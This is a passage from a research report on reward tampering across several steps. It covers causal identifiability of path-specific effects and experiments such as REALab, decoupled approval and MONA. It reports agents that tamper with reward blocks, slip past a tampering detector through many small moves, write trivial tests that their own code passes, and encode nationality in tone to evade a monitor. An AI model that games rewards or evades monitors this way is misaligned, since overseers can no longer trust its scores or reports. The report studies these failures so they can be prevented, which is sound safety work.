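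An ordinary experiment can estimate each factor, but multiplying the first two assumes that the draft under one action is independent of the evaluator under the other. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists an independence assumption of this kind, between variables in different hypothetical worlds, among the requirements for estimating such an effect. Didelez wants to avoid this untestable assumption.

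With two steps, the first draft can influence the second reward in two ways. A good first draft makes the next one better, along S_2 → S_3 → R_3, and may also change the manager's standards, along S_2 → E_3 → R_3. The path-specific objective cuts the arrow from S_2 to E_3, so S_2 must take its new value as an input to S_3 and its default value as an input to E_3. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness.

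Their theorem says that experiments cannot identify the path-specific effect if some variable W, other than the action, meets two conditions. The kept arrows must lead from the action to W and on to the reward, and another path from W to the reward must contain a removed arrow. If no such variable exists and the noise terms are independent, experiments can identify the effect. Farquhar and colleagues mistakenly restate the theorem to say that an effect is unidentifiable when there is "no" such variable. Their own example, in which a state is such a variable, fits the original version, as does the later statement in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*.

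Farquhar and colleagues conclude that only one-step effects are identifiable from experiments. This is right for their general template, but longer effects can be identifiable in a diagram with fewer arrows. In the two-draft example with a plain second draft, the first draft's quality does not affect the manager's leniency, so there is no recanting witness and the two-step effect is identifiable.

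An invented case, adapted from a counterexample by Avin and colleagues, shows what goes wrong. A draft is good (S_2 = 1) or poor (S_2 = 0), depending on whether it is flattering and on which of three equally likely topics it covers. The developer has no record of the topics. Two models are possible:

| Topic | Model 1, plain | Model 1, flattering | Model 2, plain | Model 2, flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
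| 1 | poor | good | good | good |
| 2 | good | poor | good | poor |
| 3 | good | poor | poor | poor |

In both models, two thirds of plain drafts and one third of flattering drafts are good. The two models predict the same results for every experiment if the next draft is as good as the first (S_3 = S_2), the manager is generous only after a good draft (E_3 = S_2), and the second reward is S_3·E_3.

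The two models differ on the path-specific effect. If the first draft is flattering but the manager's standards follow their default course, the second reward is 1 only on topics where both versions would have been good. This never happens in Model 1 and happens a third of the time in Model 2. After a plain draft, the average second reward is 2/3 in both models. If flattery also adds a legitimate 0.5 to the first reward, flattering changes the objective by 0.5 + 0 − 0.667 = −0.167 in Model 1 and by 0.5 + 0.333 − 0.667 = +0.167 in Model 2. The assistant should therefore flatter only in Model 2, but the developer cannot determine by any experiment which model is true.

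*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) sets out which effects remain identifiable in the standard case. In the assistant example, the developer can find the total effect that passes through the draft, which is −1/3 on the second reward in both models. Experiments cannot show how much of this effect passed through the manager's standards, which the developer needs to know to judge whether the assistant tampered.

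Linear models are an exception, as Avin and colleagues note. If the second reward were S_3 + E_3, its average would be 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 in both models, because the average of a sum depends only on the separate averages. The pleading example relies on this exception. Its diagram has no recanting witness with one or two steps, but with three or more, the second copy of pressure is a recanting witness because it affects the score both directly and through leniency. Three is also the smallest number of steps that gave the correct sign. Without linearity, experiments therefore could not estimate a diagram with enough steps to give the correct sign.

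Coarser diagrams are not always easier to work with, because dropping variables can leave two-headed arrows, which represent hidden common causes. Diagrams with these arrows need a more general test, Shpitser's recanting district criterion. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) compares this criterion with results for linear models.

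### What assumptions and simulators recover

The developer can calculate limits on the change in the objective without further assumptions. Both versions of a draft are good on between none and a third of the topics, so the objective changes by between −0.167 and +0.167. If the developer knew that flattery never turns a poor draft into a good one, they could rule out Model 1 and calculate the change as exactly +0.167.

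Farquhar and colleagues mention counterfactual independence as an assumption that makes the effects identifiable. Here it would mean that the quality of the flattering version is independent of the quality of the plain one. Both would then be good with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222, and the objective would change by +0.056, which is wrong for both models.

A simulator can avoid the problem by running the same topic twice, with and without flattery. But if a developer builds the simulator only from experimental results, its answer depends on which of the two models the developer happened to program. The answer is reliable when the program is the real system, as it may be for an agent that works in software and is scored by a reward model.

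A designer who only wants to remove the incentive has an easier task. Fixing the evaluator at its current value requires no quantity from a second world, and sampling its trajectory from a separate run of a trusted policy amounts to assuming independence. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such approximations can be inaccurate, but each one still removes the incentive, even though the true path-specific effect is unknown.

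Gong and Zhu find it strange that observing an extra variable can make an effect unidentifiable. Their alternative definition of path-specific effects avoids this problem, but it defines a different effect, so we could not use its value to tell which of the two models was true. Splitting the action into components, as in the four-group trial, changes the question in another way. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) shows that a path-specific effect is identifiable exactly when the effect of the matching intervention on the separate components is identifiable.

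### Knowing the rules at a shorter scale

Even a simulator needs rules for a single step, and shortening the step requires new rules. A developer may know how a week of flattery changes a manager without knowing what one compliment does in an hour. *Continuous Time Bayesian Networks* (Nodelman, Shelton and Koller, 2013) adds that models with a fixed step have to represent the whole system at the pace of its fastest part. If a manager's mood changes by the minute, a model with one-minute steps has 1,440 copies of every variable per day, including a reward model that changes once a night.

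Nodelman and colleagues replace the time steps with rates. In one of their examples, a hungry person who is not eating starts to eat at a rate of 2 per hour, which means after half an hour on average. Each variable has a table of rates for every combination of its parents' values, and the graph may contain loops. The modeller can use the rates to calculate probabilities for any interval, and can skip periods without observations. However, the modeller still has to know the rates, and exact calculations still need a table that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

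Mogensen and colleagues make the diagram smaller. Their rolled graph, like the process graphs of Aalen and colleagues, has one node for each whole process and an arrow wherever an earlier copy of one process affects a later copy of another. A test called δ-separation shows which processes are locally independent, so a researcher can check whether hidden common causes would bias an estimate.

Rolled graphs omit timing, so different unrolled diagrams can have the same rolled graph. Suppose a reward model scores an assistant only in the first week, and the developers retrain it on the assistant's drafts only in the second. The rolled graph has a path from the drafts through the reward model to the scores, although every retraining comes after the last score. A rolled graph can therefore wrongly suggest that tampering is possible, but it never misses a real path, because every arrow between two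 processes in the unrolled diagram also appears in the rolled graph.

A rolled graph also can't show whether every path through the evaluator contains a retained copy of E, so a modeller can't use it to decide which copies are safe to drop. If one process affects another within a single step, δ-separation can wrongly imply that a dependence is absent. Mogensen and colleagues mark such effects with a second type of arrow and use a stricter test.

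### How many steps the pleading example needs

At a horizon of 2, the error in the legitimate part of the pleading effect was about 0.135Δ. With n steps, Δ = 2/n, so the error is about 0.271/n, and getting it below 0.01 takes 28 steps.

The last column of the table below estimates how much data the developer would need for the direct effect of pressure on the next score to be twice its standard error. The estimate assumes that the developer compares steps that begin with one unit of pressure to steps that begin with none, and that every score reading has random error with a standard deviation of 1.

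| Steps n | Error | Nodes | Paths | Readings needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.068 | 15 | 10 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 33 | 55 | 1,900 |
| 28 | 0.0097 | 87 | 406 | 8,400 |
| 271 | 0.0010 | 816 | 36,856 | 605,000 |

A laptop can solve any of these diagrams in a moment. Collecting enough readings to estimate them is harder, because the effect of one step shrinks with its length while the measurement error stays the same. When steps are short, halving their length therefore quadruples the number of readings needed, but only doubles the number available in the same period.

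Using the short step only for leniency reduces the 28-step diagram from 87 nodes to 33, but all 29 copies of leniency must stay. If the horizon of 2 stands for two weeks, someone has to test the manager's leniency every twelve hours, and that many tests may well change how the manager marks.

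## What have experiments shown about tampering across several steps?

If frequent tests change how a manager grades work, an experiment on a human evaluator may change what it measures. Researchers have mostly avoided this problem by building evaluators they can reset and copy, such as a pair of blocks in a virtual room, a camera on a grid or a language model.

### Rewards stored in movable blocks

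In REALab, Kumar and colleagues removed the protected channel through which a simulated agent normally gets its reward. The agent collects apples in a virtual room, where the distance between two blocks represents its reward. To send a new reward, the system repositions the "offset" block and leaves the "base" block alone. Shoving the offset block therefore makes only the next reading wrong, because the system then repositions that block, while shoving the base block makes every later reading wrong. This makes the base block's position part of the evaluator state.

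In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained several agents in such a room. Small apples were worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 but ended the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
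|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, rewarded through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with a protected reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent's reward did not depend on the blocks, so its 6 per cent shows how often an agent disturbs them by accident.

A neural network trained on the true rewards, used in place of a person, scored each of the approval agents' actions. Each score already took the action's later consequences into account, so the agents maximised only the next score. The plain approval agent did not go looking for blocks, because looking only one step ahead gave it no reason to seek out chances to tamper. But it could still gain from tampering immediately, so when its route to the apples passed close to a block, it threw the block to raise its next reading and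 then went back to the apples.

Decoupling addresses this remaining incentive. Suppose an overseer gives honest work a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, and that tampering adds 5 to the agent's next score. A plain approval agent receives 1 after working and 5 after tampering, so it learns to tamper. A decoupled agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks for a score on the other. If it tampers half the time, its average score is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 when it asks about work and 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 when it asks about tampering. The bonus raises both averages equally, so work still scores 1 higher.

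This works only if the bonus is the same whichever action the agent asks about. A manager who enjoys compliments may start to approve of compliments in particular, and then the two averages no longer rise together. Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption too strong for many real settings.

The detector's results show that judging acts one at a time can miss tampering spread over several steps. The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that had trained against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. In the pleading example, many short pushes escaped detection by a fixed threshold in much the same way.

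These results come from two training runs per agent, and the ordinary agent's tampering rate differed by about 20 percentage points between runs. Both 2020 papers also point out that an agent can complete a whole tampering sequence in a single step if one action is a high-level instruction that sets off a long series of movements, but neither paper tested this.

### Path-specific objectives in two simulations

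In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues classified decoupled approval as a kind of policy baseline in which the default course of action comes from sampling the agent's own policy a second time. They also tested path-specific objectives in two of their own simulations. These objectives leave out effects that pass through a protected part of the state.

In the first, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river to clear the path, which earns nothing in itself. A standard agent does this and then takes the short way, earning 10 in total. The path-specific agent evaluates its plans as if the person stayed on the path, so it expects no reward from the short way and takes the long way, earning 1.

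They then made the agent act at random a tenth of the time. Although it did not plan to push the person in, it sometimes did so through a random action and then took the shorter path this had cleared. Its average reward rose to 1.43.

The barging task can also illustrate the effect of a longer step, although the experiment did not test one. Suppose that one step covers two moves, and the model records the person's position only at the start and end of the step. "Barge, then take the short way" is then a single action. It earns 10 when the person starts on the path, and no recorded position lies between the action and the reward. The path-specific objective would therefore credit the agent with the full 10, so the agent would barge. The condition for safe coarsening is meant to exclude this failure.

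The second simulation, which Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had designed, modelled a recommender system with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Every 10 steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful, which favoured recommenders that had made their users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues recalculated the selection score as if users' preferences had followed a default course.

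Across 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds, all three ways of setting the default course slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it. They added less than 15 per cent to training time and did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. Users' tastes changed even when the recommendations were completely random, so the protected state was not stable.

The length of the experiment also mattered, because a shorter one would have made an older remedy look effective. That remedy, which moves recommenders between groups of users at every step, reduced drift at first by slowing learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences ended up drifting further.

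### Training one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", limits what training can optimise instead of subtracting a path from the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes rewards from the end of an episode back to the actions that led to them. Under MONA, an action gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. Later rewards are therefore no longer utility nodes for the present action, and by the path criterion the agent has no incentive to control later states. It still has an incentive to control the present state and the approval it is about to receive, for example by misleading the overseer about the action.

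The experiments target multi-step reward hacking, in which a high return requires at least two steps. Only some of this is tampering. The closest case in the paper is a programming task in which a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, helps to write its own evaluator. It first writes ten tests, which an overseer scores for correctness but not for coverage. It then writes code, which earns reward for passing those tests. The tests are an evaluator state that the first action sets and the second reward depends on.

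With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. On one sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model's code sorted the list. The ordinarily trained model earned a higher measured reward than the MONA model, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests. Both had the same overseer and step-by-step rewards, in ten runs each. The setting was somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve, and they believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

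In a second task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The model scored +1 for matching that decision and −1 for a mismatch, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model exceeded this while almost never alerting the monitor, because it had learned to describe the same facts in a gloomier tone for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped only the nationality, its performance collapsed, while the MONA model's didn't change. This hack evades the monitor without altering it, so it is evidence more about two-step planning than about tampering.

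In the third task, Camera Dropbox, the agent can tamper with a sensor. On a four-by-four grid, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole unseen, and then push in the first as well.

In this experiment, the agent optimised over horizons ranging from 1 move to all 50. With accurate approval, an agent that looked one move ahead did the task as intended, and agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. With very noisy approval, agents with the shortest horizons often failed at the task, but some intermediate horizon still gave good performance without hacking. In a variant where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, the agent could look further ahead before it began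 to hack.

MONA could also remove the hack from an agent that already used it, as well as keep an agent from discovering it. When training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent learned the intended behaviour under MONA.

Ordinary training doesn't always find a multi-step strategy, though. In a series of auctions, two agents could have earned more by taking turns winning at a very low price. They tried signals for this, such as opening with a bid of 0.01 or 0.0001 to reveal how much they could pay, but then went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA.

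### What counts as a step

Whether MONA prevents a hack depends on where one step ends and the next begins. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues define a step as bounded by a reward or by a response from the environment that the agent could take into account. One turn of dialogue or one request to a website would count as a step. MONA does not prevent a hack that fits within a single step. In its second turn of the programming task, for example, the model could look at the expected answers and write code that just returns them one by one.

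MONA would also fail to prevent the trivial tests if the model wrote the tests and the code in one reply. All the reward would then belong to a single step, so MONA would train the model exactly as ordinary reinforcement learning does. The researchers advise choosing the largest step that an overseer can evaluate accurately, provided it is too small to allow an unacceptably dangerous act.

Choosing the step in MONA is the nearest practical counterpart to choosing Δ in an unrolled diagram, but it changes what the agent learns, whereas Δ changes how a modeller describes the agent. A calculation made for this report connects the two choices for the pleading assistant. Suppose that training credits one unit of pressure only with the score at the end of a window of length h, and that the overseer's approval adds nothing. The credit is then ½h(h − 1)·e^−h, which is also the weight of the direct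 arrow from pressure to the next score in a diagram with Δ = h. It is −0.076 for a window of 0.5 and +0.135 for a window of 2. The assistant learns to plead if the window is longer than 1, the same step length at which pleading begins to look like honest work in the diagram.

A short step does not prevent tampering if approval depends on what happens later. In the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary. The trained model quickly learned to write in a tone that led the frozen copy to use nationality, and the hack came back. In the diagram, approval based on outcomes restores the path from the action through later states to the agent's utility. MONA therefore needs an overseer who judges whether a plan looks good without waiting to see the result, but the agent then won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't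 understand.

Even suitable approval does not guarantee that an agent will avoid tampering across several steps. An act may bring enough immediate reward for the agent to learn it and also happen to set up a later hack. For example, a compliment could improve today's draft and make the manager lenient tomorrow.

### Later work

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested MONA with a learned overseer, replacing ideal approval with classifiers trained to predict intended and hacked behaviour. In the data released with MONA, the agent hacked in 91.5 per cent of episodes after ordinary training and in none after MONA training with ideal approval. Heath's best agent trained with the classifiers never hacked either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under ideal approval.

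This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Heath tested horizons of 1 and 4 moves and left longer ones to future work.

A grader might also gradually change its standards over a conversation with many turns. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a language model as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model built from psychologists' preferences. The reward model's scores kept rising, but performance on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end. By then about 60 per cent of replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start. Letting the counsellor converse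 with a simulated user over several turns did not prevent reward hacking. The reward model stayed fixed during training, so this was gaming rather than tampering.

Their own method does let the evaluator change. Every five training steps, another language model reads a sample of replies and may add a penalty for a pattern the reward model seems to favour. The method drops a penalty once no sampled reply triggers it. With these penalties, the final benchmark score was 3.80. Like the revised rubrics in RARE, the penalties are an evaluator state that the agent's output influences at known times, and the designers intend that influence.

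*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests, as a direction for research rather than a result, that exploitation may become worse over longer horizons because a model can work through a series of intermediate actions. There is therefore little direct evidence about agents that shift a grader's standards over many turns.

### An experiment that would vary the step

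None of these experiments varies the length of a step while keeping the task the same. Camera Dropbox comes closest, but it varies the optimisation horizon and the difficulty of the hack, and each step is always one move. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues treat a shorter step as roughly equivalent to a shorter horizon, which is plausible but untested.

The same grid could test whether step length and horizon are interchangeable. The board, rewards, approval function and 50-move limit would stay the same. The agent would commit to 1, 2, 5 or 10 moves before seeing the board again, and MONA would optimise one such group of moves at a time. Comparison agents would choose each move separately but optimise over the same number of moves. If step length and horizon are interchangeable, agents that commit to five moves should block the camera about as often as agents that look five moves ahead. A large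 difference would mean that the agent's ability to respond partway through matters.

A second part of the experiment would keep the same trained agents and vary only the diagram. The researchers would record the camera's view every 1, 2, 5 or 10 moves and calculate how much of the reward came from blocking the camera. They could check each answer against a rerun in which the camera sees the hole throughout. The camera affects the reward only when a box drops, so the answer should be right whenever the records include the camera's view at that moment and may be wrong when they don't.

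Blocking a camera is a poor model of how a manager's leniency builds up and fades. To study changing leniency, researchers could use a language model as the grader, keep the conversation history in its context, and vary the number of messages between scores while fixing the total number of messages per conversation. A fresh copy of the grader could score the same drafts without the surrounding messages, which would show how much of each score came from a change in standards. The researchers would also have to match the total number of scores across conditions, for instance by running more conversations when scores are rare. Otherwise, an agent with more messages between scores might tamper less only because it had learned less.
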